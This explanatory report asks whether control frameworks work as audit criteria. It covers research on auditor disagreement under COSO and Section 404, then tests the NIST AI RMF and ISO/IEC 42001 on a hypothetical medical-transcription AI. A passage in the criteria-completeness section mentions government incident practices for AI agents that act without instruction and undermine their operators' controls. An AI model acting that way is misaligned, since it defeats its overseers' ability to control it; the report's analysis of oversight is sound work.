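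Correlation is also an imperfect measure of whether two auditors would reach the same conclusion under Section 404. Suppose one auditor rates four companies 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a six-point scale, and another rates the same companies 1, 2, 3 and 4. The correlation is 1, but if a company needs a 4 to pass, the first auditor passes three companies and the second passes only one.

*Assessing Control Risk* (Morton and Felix, 1990) reports an experiment that measured the risk ratings of 64 auditors from the six largest firms. The auditors read a description of a company's controls over its customers' debts, which were strong in one version and weak in another. Each auditor rated the risk that a material error would get past the controls, from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest). Half of them followed a procedure modelled on the auditing standard that had just come into force, under which an auditor may lower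 the rating only as far as the evidence supports. The other half stated what they believed the risk to be.

The researchers divided the auditors into eight groups of seven to nine and gave everyone in a group the same facts and instructions. In four of the groups, the ratings ranged from 2 to 5. On average, the auditors could tell good controls from bad. When they saw test results and followed the evidence procedure, their average rating was 2.81 for the strong version and 3.94 for the weak one. Neither procedure clearly produced more agreement than the other. The auditors also disagreed on the next decision, how many customers to ask to confirm what they owed. In one group the answers ranged from 25 to 125.

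Morton and Felix cautioned that their groups were too small to support general conclusions and that agreement does not imply accuracy, since a profession could agree on a bad answer. They still thought agreement worth measuring, partly because an auditor who defends her work in court often relies on expert witnesses to testify that other auditors would have done the same.

### The judge and the missing component

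Some of the disagreement comes from differences among the auditors themselves. Yetton and Zimmer (1982) found that auditors' dogmatism and tolerance of ambiguity affected their ratings of payroll controls. They also found slightly lower agreement among more experienced auditors, while other researchers had found the opposite.

Training appears to matter too. Haron (1996), in *Internal and external auditors*, had 64 pairs of British auditors, each a company's internal auditor and an external one, rate payroll systems with eight controls. The two professions agreed more closely than researchers had found in the United States, and Haron suggested that British auditors had more similar qualifications. If so, how consistently auditors apply the same criteria could vary by country.

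An assessor's position may also affect the result. *A comparison of finance officer and auditor assessments of municipal internal control* (1995) reports that, in a sample of Michigan municipalities, finance officers on average rated their own controls more favourably than auditors from a regional firm did. The officers knew more about the controls but also had more to lose from a bad rating, and the comparison does not show which group was closer to the truth.

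Most of these experiments covered only the controls that are easiest to rate. In *Developing a Standardised Model for Internal Control Evaluation*, O'Leary (2004) reviewed several attempts to model auditors' judgements and found that they concentrated on detailed procedures and largely ignored the control environment. He quotes an auditor with twenty years' experience who complained that one experiment omitted "the good stuff", meaning management's competence and integrity. Auditors will probably disagree more about whether a chief executive sets a good example than about whether a payroll system separates duties well enough.

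On the other hand, the experiments left out things that help auditors agree. Each participant worked alone from a short description, whereas an auditor on a real engagement can ask questions, consult colleagues and answer to a senior partner who reviews the file. Participants also seldom received the materiality figure and the definition of a material weakness that now decide most conclusions.

The experiments therefore make Leech and Gupta's claim plausible but do not prove it. The studies from before 1992 could not have tested COSO, and none of the studies described here gave COSO's text to some auditors and a different text to others. They measured how much auditors disagree when each relies on her own training, and a framework should reduce that disagreement.

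A direct test could have 60 auditors read the same file on a company with one ambiguous weakness and report whether its controls were effective, with 30 using the 1992 text and 30 using the 2013 principles. If 24 of the first group said yes and six said no, two auditors picked at random from that group would agree 67 percent of the time. If 28 of the second group said yes and two said no, the figure would be 87 percent, which would be evidence that the principles had made auditors' answers more consistent.

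### What PCAOB inspectors have found

Unlike the experimenters, the PCAOB's inspectors see real audits. They read the files from some of each firm's audits, usually the riskier ones. In 2010 they inspected 309 audits that covered both the accounts and the controls. In 46 of them, or 15 percent, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion on the controls. In 39 of those 46, it had not gathered enough to support its opinion on the accounts either. The following year, the share with too little evidence on controls rose to 22 percent. Howard (2014), in *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control over Financial Reporting (Digest Summary)*, warned investment professionals that such deficiencies could compromise companies' accounts.

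For 2024 the PCAOB's staff reported serious deficiencies in 39 percent of all the audits they inspected, down from 46 percent in 2023. These rates are not comparable with the earlier ones, because they also count faults in the audit of the financial statements and include companies whose auditors did not have to report on controls. They also don't represent audits in general, because the inspectors do not choose files at random.

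A deficiency in an audit means the auditor did not do enough work. The company's controls may have been excellent, and a second auditor who did the work properly might have reached the same verdict. The faults that inspectors described after 2010 were mostly of this kind, and auditors can make them even when the criteria are clear. Auditors had not tested the controls that addressed the main risks, had accepted a manager's review without examining how precise it was, or had tested a control in the summer and not checked that it still worked in December.

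Some auditors found deficiencies but did not properly evaluate how serious they were. This is the only common fault that comes close to the charge against COSO. Leech and Gupta reported inconsistent answers on that decision, but it depends more on the SEC's and the PCAOB's definition of a material weakness than on COSO's text.

Researchers have used the inspectors' records to study why companies that correct their accounts have often not reported a material weakness beforehand. In *Why do Auditors Fail to Report Material Weaknesses in Internal Controls?*, a working paper for the PCAOB, Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka identify a significant cause that others had overlooked: auditors fail to identify the relevant controls to evaluate. An auditor who never looks at the control over December's sales can't disagree with a colleague about whether it works, and she issues a clean opinion because she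 has found no weakness.

According to Calvin (2017), PCAOB board member Jeanette Franzel asked academics in 2015 to explore whether auditors were properly discovering and disclosing all material weaknesses. The concern here, too, is that many auditors may reach the same wrong answer, which would falsely reassure an investor who looked only at how often auditors agree.

Published reports can't show whether two auditors would reach the same answer either. Management and the auditor discuss their findings before either of them reports, so their agreement may only mean that the finance director gave in. Even without such discussions, chance alone could produce high agreement. If two auditors each independently passed 90 percent of companies at random, they would still agree on about 82 percent of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

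### Seventeen chances to disagree

Under the 2013 framework the auditor has to reach a conclusion on each of seventeen principles, and each conclusion is a chance to differ from another auditor. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that two auditors agree on any one principle 95 percent of the time, and that their disagreements are independent of each other. The chance that they agree on all seventeen is

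0.95^17 ≈ 0.42

or about 42 percent. To agree on the whole list nine times out of ten, they would have to agree on each principle 99.4 percent of the time.

Nobody has measured the 95 percent agreement rate, and the assumption that disagreements are independent is doubtful. An auditor who is strict about the board is probably strict about staff competence as well, so disagreements are likely to cluster in the same companies. The auditors would agree on all 17 principles 95 percent of the time if their disagreements always occurred together, but only 15 percent of the time if no company ever produced more than one, since 17 × 5 percent is 85 percent.

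Agreement on the verdict also matters more than agreement on the whole list. If a company meets all seventeen principles, two auditors who each wrongly fail any given principle about 2.6 percent of the time will agree on that principle 95 percent of the time. But if a single failed principle makes the controls ineffective, each auditor will wrongly judge the company's controls ineffective about 36 percent of the time, and their verdicts will differ about 46 percent of the time.

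The auditors would disagree much less often if they also asked whether each failure could let a material error into the accounts. If they decide that only one in five of their failed principles could, each auditor fails the sound company about 8 percent of the time, and their verdicts differ about 15 percent of the time. This is a practical reason to read COSO's 2013 rule in the way its text favours, under which a principle fails in a Section 404 audit only if its weakness amounts to a material weakness. Under Burns and Herrygers's reading, which starts from the principle, the verdicts would differ nearer to 46 percent of the time.

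### The defence of general criteria

COSO's defenders can point out that the SEC asked only for reasonably consistent measurements, whereas Leech and Gupta doubted that anyone could reach a verdict "unequivocally" and on a "consistently repeatable basis". The attestation standard behind the SEC's test also allows for some disagreement. Defenders can argue that COSO, like X-rays that doctors sometimes read differently, can be useful even when auditors don't always agree.

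That reply is fair, but neither the SEC nor anyone else has said how much disagreement is reasonable. Most people would accept two auditors reaching opposite conclusions on one company in 50, but most investors would want to know if it happened on one in four. Neither Leech and Gupta nor the SEC can show whether the rate is too high.

A second defence is that auditors do not use COSO alone. The PCAOB's auditing standard and the definition of a material weakness supply the instructions and the pass mark that Leech's grammar book lacks. The PCAOB can also improve consistency by changing these texts without any change to COSO. It tried this in 2007, when it replaced "more than remote" with "reasonable possibility" in the definition of a material weakness. The two phrases mean the same in accounting, but the PCAOB had found that some auditors read the old one as covering much less likely errors.

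Like the reply to Leitch, this defence works better for controls over invoices and stock than for integrity or the board's independence. Two auditors may both know that $2 million is material and still disagree about whether a bullying chief executive makes an error of that size reasonably possible. Leech and Gupta's criticism is strongest here, and so far neither the PCAOB nor the SEC has given auditors a more precise test.

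Defenders also warn that more detailed criteria would turn the evaluation into box-ticking. Leech and Gupta's own letter offers some support for this. They complained that auditors set compulsory minimum sample sizes, documented every process that fed the accounts, and tested controls that did not matter. Much of this happened because auditors cautiously interpreted a long and detailed auditing standard. The standard specified how much work to do, but auditors still disagreed about which weaknesses were serious.

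Some attempts to automate the judgement failed because of the same difficulty. O'Leary reports that an audit partner who had to introduce an expert system at his firm thought it was an attempt to quantify the unquantifiable. O'Leary designed a simpler matrix and had 94 auditors from five firms use it on an imaginary company alongside their firm's own method. They rated the two about equally useful overall, though auditors at two of the firms thought the matrix less complete. His results suggest that firms could accept a common method, but they do not show that auditors would agree more if they used one, because he asked for the auditors' opinions of the matrix.

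Detailed criteria can be useful because they help auditors reach the same answer. For example, auditors will agree about whether a company has two people sign every cheque. But they may then stop asking whether either signer looked at the invoice. A standard-setter who wants consistent answers therefore has to check that the criteria still address what investors care about.

### Scores instead of a verdict

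Leech and Gupta proposed that the SEC drop the yes-or-no verdict. Their model was the Malcolm Baldrige award, which the United States gives to organisations for the quality of their management. Its examiners score each applicant on several dimensions, so the applicant can see where it did badly and what to improve. An auditor could similarly give a company a high score for its control activities and a low one for risk assessment.

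If auditors scored controls instead of reporting only pass or fail, small disagreements between them would look small. For example, if the scale runs to 100, 60 is a pass, and each auditor's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of five points, two auditors' scores for a company with a true score of 62 will differ by about six points on average. An investor who reads 59 from one and 65 from the other would learn much the same thing about the company. If the auditors report only pass or fail, their verdicts will conflict about 45 percent of the time. For a company with a true score of 75, the verdicts would hardly ever conflict.

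But in that example the score shows the auditors' disagreement without reducing it. The auditors in Morton and Felix's study used a graded scale and still gave the same company anything from 2 to 5. Someone would also have to decide how to combine the dimensions. With a simple average, excellent invoice checks could make up for a dishonest finance director, which COSO's 2013 rule on major deficiencies prevents. Lenders and stock exchanges would probably set their own pass marks, and a company one point short would argue with its auditor over that point.

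Existing rules already give auditors a rough scale of deficiencies, significant deficiencies and material weaknesses, but companies have to disclose only the material weaknesses to investors. The SEC could give investors part of the benefit of grading by requiring companies to publish significant deficiencies too. If a weakness fell on the border between the two categories, a lenient auditor would call it a significant deficiency and a strict one would call it a material weakness, but investors would learn of it either way. However, managers and auditors would then have a new border to argue over, between significant deficiencies and lesser ones.

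### Reporting the risk that remains

Leech and Gupta also proposed reporting residual risk, the risk of error that remains with controls in place, instead of whether the controls are effective. Management would start from a figure in the accounts, such as stock, and list what could make it wrong. It would rank those risks, identify the controls that reduce the main ones, and record what could still go wrong. Management and the audit committee would then decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

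The auditor's task would also change to examining how management had identified the remaining risks and whether it had described them reliably. If she found major faults, she would report a "Material Weakness in Management's Assessment Process". She could also use the description to decide where to do extra work on the accounts.

The Institute of Management Accountants adopted the idea in its 2006 discussion paper, most of which Leech wrote. The Institute suggested that management and the auditor should agree on whether the remaining risk was low enough for the accounts to be reliable, and hoped this would end costly arguments over how many controls to test. It also wanted managers to measure how often their processes produce errors, as manufacturers do, and to rely less on inspection afterwards.

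Starting from the risks is sound, and the SEC and the PCAOB both moved that way in 2007. They kept the verdict on effectiveness, however, and there is good reason to keep it. "Acceptable" is also a yes-or-no judgement, and under Leech and Gupta's proposal the people who prepared the accounts would make it. Investors bear much of the loss from a misstatement, while management has to defend the budget that pays for the controls. The finance officers in Michigan give reason to be wary of how managers may rate their own systems.

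Residual risk is also hard to measure. If a finance director puts the chance of a material misstatement at 3 percent a year and the auditor puts it at 8 percent, ten years without a misstatement would not show who was right, because that would happen 74 percent of the time at the lower rate and 43 percent of the time at the higher one. A payments department that handles 40,000 invoices a year can measure its error rate, and managers should use such figures where they have them, but nobody can similarly measure the risk that a chief executive will falsify the accounts.

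Companies could adopt the proposal's fuller disclosure of control problems without abolishing the verdict. Leech and Gupta analysed more than 500 disclosures of control problems that companies filed with the SEC, most of them before the first Section 404 reports. They found that companies often failed to explain which risk they had left uncovered, which figures it threatened, or how they had fixed it. If a company discloses that nobody compares December's sales with customers' receipts, investors can judge the danger for themselves, even if two auditors would disagree about whether to call it a material weakness.

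## Testing the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as audit criteria

Anyone who reports on how a company manages the risks of its AI systems also needs criteria. The obvious candidates are the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and ISO/IEC 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Like COSO's framework, both have to fit almost any organisation, but an auditor who uses them has no accounting rules or materiality figure to rely on.

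Suppose a company sells software that listens to medical consultations and writes the doctor's notes, including drugs and doses. Its customers use it to produce a million notes a year. In a test on 2,000 recordings, eight notes (0.4 percent) contain a wrong drug or dose. At that rate, about 4,000 notes a year would contain such an error, and auditors have no accepted rule for deciding whether that is too many.

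### NIST's four functions

NIST released version 1.0 of the AI RMF in January 2023, and organisations use it voluntarily. According to the agency's web page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the aim is to help them manage risks to individuals, organisations and society. NIST divides the work into four functions:

- Govern covers policies, responsibilities and culture, and it runs through the other three. At the medical-notes company, it would include deciding who has the authority to stop a release.
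- Map means working out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. The company might list noisy emergency departments and drugs with similar names.
- Measure means testing the system and tracking its risks, for example by counting wrong doses.
- Manage means deciding what to do about those risks, including whether to release the system at all, and responding when something goes wrong.

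These functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome in a sentence or two, much as COSO's principles do. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) states that the actions are not a checklist and not necessarily a series of steps in order. NIST offers suggestions in a separate playbook and adapts the framework to particular settings through "profiles". It published a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for one on critical infrastructure in April 2026.

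NIST is also revising the framework. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a post on a website about risk templates, reported in March that no single new version had appeared and that the four functions would stay. In summer 2026 NIST still described the revision as in progress. An auditor who uses the framework should therefore name version 1.0 in her report, since the same company might get a different result under the next version.

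### ISO/IEC 42001's clauses and controls

ISO/IEC 42001 dates from December 2023 and sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to run its AI work. India adopted the text without changes in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). CEN, a European standards body, approved it without changes in March 2026, according to the European edition of ISO's *Information technology* (2023).

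The auditable requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, as the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained* notes. A company must do the following:

- Clause 4: identify its role, the people its AI systems affect, and the boundaries of the management system.
- Clause 5: have top management adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities.
- Clause 6: set criteria for acceptable risk, assess and treat risks, and assess the effects of its systems on individuals and societies, including through foreseeable misuse.
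- Clause 7: provide resources, competent staff and documents.
- Clause 8: carry out its plans and monitor whether its controls are effective.
- Clause 9: measure performance, conduct internal audits and have top management review the results.
- Clause 10: correct failures to meet the requirements and look for their causes.

Annex A adds 38 controls in nine groups, which cover policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the life cycle of AI systems, data, information for outsiders, use, and relations with suppliers and customers. One control requires a process for staff to report concerns, and another requires the company to record where its data came from. Annex B explains how to implement each control, but as with COSO's points of focus, a company does not have to justify ignoring this guidance.

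ISO/IEC 42001 also lets a company leave out controls. The company decides which controls it needs to treat its risks, then compares them with Annex A to check that it has not missed any it needs. It records the result in a "statement of applicability", with reasons for including or excluding each control. One acceptable reason for excluding a control is that the company's own risk assessment did not find it necessary. COSO, by contrast, presumes that all seventeen of its principles apply and expects exceptions to be rare.

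A reader of a company's certificate needs to know the boundaries of its management system as well as the exclusions. If a company limits the system to one division, "the organization" means that division, and "top management" means the people who run it. The medical-notes company could put its software for family doctors inside the boundary and its new product for hospitals outside it. SAP, the German software company, publishes its statement of applicability, but companies need to make their controls available to outsiders only "as appropriate".

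### How a company gets a certificate

Independent certification bodies, rather than ISO, certify organizations, and accreditation bodies can check those certifiers. An older standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, sets the general rules for certifying management systems. ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), known as ISO/IEC 42006, adds rules for AI on what auditors must know, how to calculate audit time, and what the certificate should contain. BSI's *Information technology. Artificial intelligence. Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), the British edition, explains that auditors need specific competence criteria because this certification market is new.

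A certifier normally does the initial audit in two stages, a smaller surveillance audit every year, and a full audit again every three years. It can suspend or withdraw the certificate between full audits. A certificate therefore covers a longer period than a Section 404 opinion, which applies to one date.

The independence rules bar a certifier from advising a client on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and from conducting the client's internal audits. ISO also forbids certifiers to get around the ban by calling an internal audit an "inspection" or an "assessment". A certifier may point out opportunities for improvement during its own audit, but may not recommend a specific solution.

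Certifiers also need a rule for turning their findings into a decision. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a "major nonconformity" is one that affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and the company must correct it to be certified. This resembles COSO's major deficiency, but in a Section 404 audit the intended result is reliable accounts, as defined by outsiders, whereas a company largely defines the intended results of its own AI management system.

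### A management system and safeguards that work

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is a conclusion about the management system. An opinion that the safeguards work would need different evidence. At the medical-notes company, a safeguard might be a filter that blocks any dose above a drug's maximum. To certify the management system, an auditor can check that managers identified the risk of excessive doses, chose the filter, assigned responsibility for it and reviewed test results. To give an opinion on the filter, she would feed it excessive doses and count how many got through, and she would need to know how many failures were acceptable.

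The certificate covers more than paperwork. ISO notes that controls may not always have their intended effect, and the company must monitor whether its controls are effective and consider corrective action if they aren't. If its records show that the filter has missed one in five excessive doses since January and nobody has reacted, the certifier has good grounds to object.

But the certifier mainly examines the company's evaluation of its own controls, whereas the auditor under Section 404 must test the important controls herself. If the company tested the filter on a poor sample of prescriptions and concluded that it works, a certifier who knows little about prescribing may accept the result. ISO/IEC 42001 defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. By this definition, a company that planned to block 80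 percent of excessive doses and did so was effective.

The insurance rule reflects the same limit. Certifiers need insurance, or an equivalent, for damage they may be liable for. ISO explains that this means damage from a breach of the company's organisational obligations under ISO/IEC 42001. It is not product liability, so it does not include every harm the product does to a patient.

ISO does allow a body that certifies AI products under a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17065, to use the management-system certificate to avoid repeating tests. This makes sense for checks on staff training or document control, but it would be a mistake for the filter, which may never have had an independent test.

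### What would show failure of a NIST outcome?

Measure 2.6 is one of the most demanding of NIST's subcategories. To meet it, a company must regularly evaluate its AI system for safety risks and demonstrate that the system is safe, that the remaining risk does not exceed the company's risk tolerance, and that the system can fail safely, particularly when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge. The company's safety metrics should include reliability, real-time monitoring and how quickly the company responds to failures.

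Some evidence would plainly show a failure to meet the criteria. For example, the medical-notes company may have last tested its software for safety in February and released a new version in May. Or the auditor could play the software 25 recordings in which a passing ambulance drowns out the dose. The software fails safely if it leaves the dose blank and alerts the doctor, but not if it invents a plausible dose in six of the recordings. A second auditor with the same recordings should reach the same conclusion.

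The condition on remaining risk is harder to apply because NIST lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance. The software, which makes errors in 0.4 percent of notes, passes if the directors have decided to tolerate 0.5 percent and fails if they have decided on 0.2 percent. If they have never set a figure, the auditor cannot show that the company exceeded it. She can cite a different subcategory, Map 1.5, under which an organisation should determine and document its risk tolerances. But the company could write down 0.5 percent the following week and meet both the condition and Map 1.5.

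An auditor might rely on the word "safe" instead, and argue that 4,000 wrong doses a year are unsafe whatever the directors tolerate. Another might reply that doctors also make mistakes in their own notes, perhaps in 0.6 percent of them, so patients are better off with the software. Both arguments are reasonable, and the text gives neither auditor grounds to reject the other's. Two auditors can reach the same impasse under COSO over a chief executive's integrity, but here they disagree even though they accept the same number of errors.

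### What would show failure of an ISO control?

Control A.6.2.4 covers the same subject. The company must define and document measures for verifying and validating its AI system, and specify criteria for their use. The guidance suggests choosing test data that represent the intended use and setting acceptable error rates. The company may also list acceptable reasons for missing a target. One of ISO's examples, background noise in speech recognition, applies to the medical-notes company.

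This control is easier to audit. Suppose the company has released twelve versions in a year and requires a test before each release. The auditor asks for the criteria and test results for all twelve, and finds that eleven results are dated before the release and one is dated three days after it. Any auditor who reads the same files will find the same exception, and the company can't argue that its culture made up for the late test.

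The auditor may then find a case that the documents do not settle. The company's limit for wrong notes is 0.5 percent, and in September a new version gets 16 of 2,000 notes wrong, or 0.8 percent. Managers raise the limit to 1 percent, record that customers badly need the new features, and release the version. Under the guidance, a company that cannot meet its criteria should reconsider or manage the deficiencies, and it may also reconsider its performance requirements. One auditor may accept the change because managers documented and approved it. A stricter auditor may conclude that the limit does not count as a criterion if the company raises it whenever a version exceeds it.

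A competitor with a limit of 2 percent would not face the question. If its software produced 36 wrong notes in 2,000, or 1.8 percent, it would meet its own criteria. At a million notes a year each, the first company's new version would produce about 8,000 wrong notes and the competitor's software about 18,000. Both companies could hold the same certificate, although the one with the better software would have had a more difficult audit.

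A fixed error limit can apply to the rate measured in a test or to the true rate. The earlier version produced eight errors in 2,000, below the 0.5 percent limit, but with a sample of that size the auditor can be 90 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 0.65 percent. A company that wanted to be 90 percent sure of meeting its limit would have needed a better result or a larger test. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company decides which reading applies, and an auditor can hold it to that decision only if someone wrote it down before the test.

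### The six tests

When the SEC assessed control frameworks in 2003, it required due process and four attributes. The attestation standards also require that criteria be available to users. The table applies all six tests to the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001.

| Test | NIST AI RMF 1.0 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Due process | Meets it. NIST asked for information, published several drafts for comment and held workshops. | Meets it in substance. National standards bodies take part in drafting, and an outsider usually has to work through one of them. |
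| Freedom from bias | Version 1.0 meets it. The revision is in doubt, because the White House chose some of the deletions in advance. | The text meets it, but each company sets the limits that decide the result. |
| Consistent measurement | Fails for many outcomes unless someone adds thresholds. | Meets it for documents and procedures, and fails on how safe a system must be. |
| Completeness | Covers many kinds of harm but has no measure of severity. | Covers the management of AI broadly, but has no measure of severity and lets companies exclude controls. |
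| Relevance | Relevant to how an organisation handles AI risks. | Relevant to whether a company manages its AI work, less so to whether a given system is safe. |
| Availability | Free to everyone. | On sale. The company's own limits may be private. |

The pending revision raises the question of whether the NIST framework is biased. The agency may well invite comment on a new draft, but the government would already have ordered certain subjects removed from it. If the new version does not mention misinformation, an auditor will find it harder to fault a company whose chatbot spreads false claims about vaccines. The administration's supporters can answer that the first version was biased because it included subjects on which Americans disagree politically. ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, requires every organisation to determine whether climate change, one of those subjects, is a relevant issue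 (clause 4).

NIST's priorities have changed in other ways too. In May 2026 it changed the name of its AI Safety Consortium, a group of outside organisations that help it with AI measurement, to the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) reports that the agency wanted the name to reflect new goals, including innovation and adoption, and that the group would continue some of its earlier work. The change suggests that an auditor who adopts NIST's text accepts a greater risk than with COSO that elections could alter it, though the new name doesn't make the framework biased.

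Whether the criteria are complete depends on which company she is auditing. For the medical-notes company, either text would lead her to ask about patients, data and misuse. For a developer of the most capable models, NIST's generative AI profile helps, since it includes the risk that a model makes it easier to obtain chemical or biological weapons. Other dangers arise before anyone uses the product. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices that NIST and two US security agencies issued in October 2026. They address incidents during training and evaluation in which AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls. The practices range from preparing for such incidents to confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work.

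These practices are separate from the AI RMF, so a company can use the framework without adopting them. ISO's control on event logs leaves a similar gap, because a company decides at which stages to keep logs, as long as it keeps them while the system is in use. A developer that logged its customers' sessions but not its agents' behaviour in a test environment could satisfy that control. Its own risk assessment ought to identify the danger and add a further control, but the audit then again depends on how well the company assessed itself.

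The price of ISO's text matters less than access to a company's statement of applicability, risk criteria and error limits, which determine what conformity meant at that company. Standards New Zealand's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) lists the 51-page standard at 434.25 New Zealand dollars before tax. A purchaser of hospital software can afford that, though a patient probably won't buy it. A user who cannot see the company's documents is like an investor who knows that the accounts contain no material error but not whether "material" means $2 million or $200 million.

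### Attempts to make them testable

Several bodies have tried to add the missing detail. The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2026 for banks and similar firms, adds the most to NIST's text. It turns the outcomes into 230 control objectives, about three for each subcategory, and gives examples of the evidence that would support each objective. This approach resembles COSO's 2006 guidance for smaller companies, which listed attributes, approaches and examples under each principle.

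The extra detail should help an assessor plan her work. She can look for a particular kind of record instead of asking whether a bank evaluates its lending model "regularly". But more items also mean more chances to disagree. If disagreements on different items were independent, two assessors would have to agree on each of 72 outcomes 99.85 percent of the time to agree on the whole list 90 percent of the time. With 230 objectives, they would have to agree on each one 99.95 percent of the time. The longer list therefore improves consistency only if each objective is much easier to judge than the outcome it came from. That is plausible for records and approvals, but less so where the assessor must decide whether a remaining risk is acceptable.

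Banks have an advantage here. Many of their AI systems affect loans, payments and fraud losses, which they already measure in money, and supervisors have long examined how they use models. Someone who applied the 230 objectives to a developer of general-purpose models would have the same questions about evidence, but without that background of financial measurement and supervision.

A second approach links NIST's outcomes to controls that companies already have. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) matches the outcomes with controls from a large existing catalogue and labels each relationship. For example, the outcome at the top of the Govern function is a "subset of" one control and "intersects with" others. The labels discourage the common assumption that a matched control covers the whole outcome. If a control only intersects with an outcome, a company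 may operate the control perfectly and still miss part of the outcome. The table may help a company avoid some duplicate testing, but the company still has to work out which parts of each outcome its controls don't cover.

In August 2026 NIST published a draft on how to test AI systems, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and invited comments until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft starts from the premise that evaluation methods differ widely between uses, so a test for medical notes may be useless for a lending model. Better test methods would help two auditors obtain the same error rate, but someone would still have to decide what rate is acceptable.

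ISO/IEC 42006 makes audits more consistent by regulating auditors' competence and time. Two certifiers who each spend twelve days at a company are more likely to notice the same problems than if one of them spends only two days there. But they may still disagree about which problems are serious, as auditors did in the early Section 404 audits despite minimum sample sizes.

In February 2026 COSO also issued guidance on internal control over generative AI, written for companies that use the technology rather than for those that build frontier models, the most capable ones. The distributor of dental supplies might let a language model compare each day's shipments with its invoices, a job that its billing supervisor used to do. The auditor can test that arrangement much as she tested the supervisor. She picks 60 days, checks the matches herself, and asks whether the model could miss $600,000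 of uninvoiced goods. She can do this because the accounts still provide the right answer and the size of error that matters.

An auditor at the company that built the language model has no such reference point. She may find that the company has a careful process for deciding whether the model could help someone attack a power station. But COSO's guidance, which was not designed for this purpose, does not specify how much help is too much.

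### The certificates that AI developers hold

AI developers and sellers have begun to obtain ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 that covered four services: Bedrock, which offers models from several companies, and tools that answer employees' questions, extract text from documents and transcribe speech. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an accredited certificate for its AI management system. SAP, which sells business software, lists the controls behind its AI management system in a statement of applicability.

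These certificates mean that an outside body found the management system, within its boundaries, in line with the standard. Amazon's certificate, for example, did not cover services missing from its list. None of the certificates is an opinion that a model is safe, or that a developer has chosen the right point at which a dangerous capability should stop a release. A certifier working to ISO/IEC 42001 can check whether Anthropic follows its own process for managing risks, but has no basis in the standard for deciding that its limits are too loose.

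A customer who wants to rely on such a certificate should ask for its scope, the version of the statement of applicability it refers to, and the names of the certifier and its accreditation body. If the customer cares about one particular danger, such as wrong doses, it should also ask for the limit the company set and the latest test result. It could then compare the medical-notes company with its competitor, which it could not do from the certificates alone.

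### The case for using them now

Both texts already exist, and outsiders had a chance to influence them. Writing new criteria takes years, as COSO's history shows, and in the meantime developers would face no outside check of this kind. Auditors can find serious failures even with a general standard. Two competent auditors would almost certainly agree that a developer falls short of ISO/IEC 42001 if it has no way for staff to report concerns, no assessment of foreseeable misuse and no internal audit.

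Preparing for an audit may also make managers pay more attention to controls, as the first Section 404 reports reportedly did. For example, a developer that has to show a certifier which person has the authority to stop a release must first decide who that person is.

Another advantage of ISO/IEC 42001 is that a company may add its own controls to those in Annex A. A developer could put the commitments from its safety framework into the statement of applicability, for example that it will test every new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks and will not release any that scores above a stated limit. The certifier would then have specific commitments to check. If the developer published the statement, readers could see the limit and notice any later change to it.

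### The case against

The strongest objection to using these frameworks as audit criteria is that they lack the supporting standards that made COSO workable. Neither NIST nor ISO supplies an equivalent of accounting principles, materiality or the definition of a material weakness, and no regulator has supplied one for AI systems in general. Auditors would therefore have the same difficulty judging whether an AI system is safe enough, which is the central question, as they have judging integrity and the control environment under COSO.

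Readers may also think the certificate covers more than it does. Investors have had lawyers, analysts and two decades of practice to help them understand what "effective internal control" excludes, and people still confuse it with good management. A hospital that sees "certified AI management system" in a brochure may reasonably assume that someone independent has checked the AI's notes.

Early use could also make the texts hard to replace, as it did with COSO's framework. Certifiers are now training staff and calculating audit times for ISO/IEC 42001. If a law later calls for audits of AI developers, legislators may adopt the certificate simply because many companies already have it.

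On balance, ISO/IEC 42001 is good enough to use now as criteria for judging whether a developer manages AI risks in an organised way, provided that the report describes that as its subject and gives the scope. The NIST framework is better as a source of questions than as a basis for an opinion, at least until someone adds thresholds for the system being audited. To give an opinion on safeguards, an auditor would need limits that the developer fixed before the tests and could not relax unnoticed. The medical-notes company could start by publishing a rule that no version goes on sale if more than 0.5 percent of its test notes contain a wrong drug or dose.

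## Writing criteria for auditing an AI developer's safety processes

Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, under a law enacted in 2026. Lawmakers listed what the auditor must report on but named no equivalent of COSO's framework for judging a developer's controls. Other recent laws and pledges on AI audits also lack such criteria, so someone will have to write them.

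### Who has promised audits, and against what

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train frontier models, meaning models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train. Each developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", usually called a safety framework, which explains how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, and how it protects unreleased models from theft.

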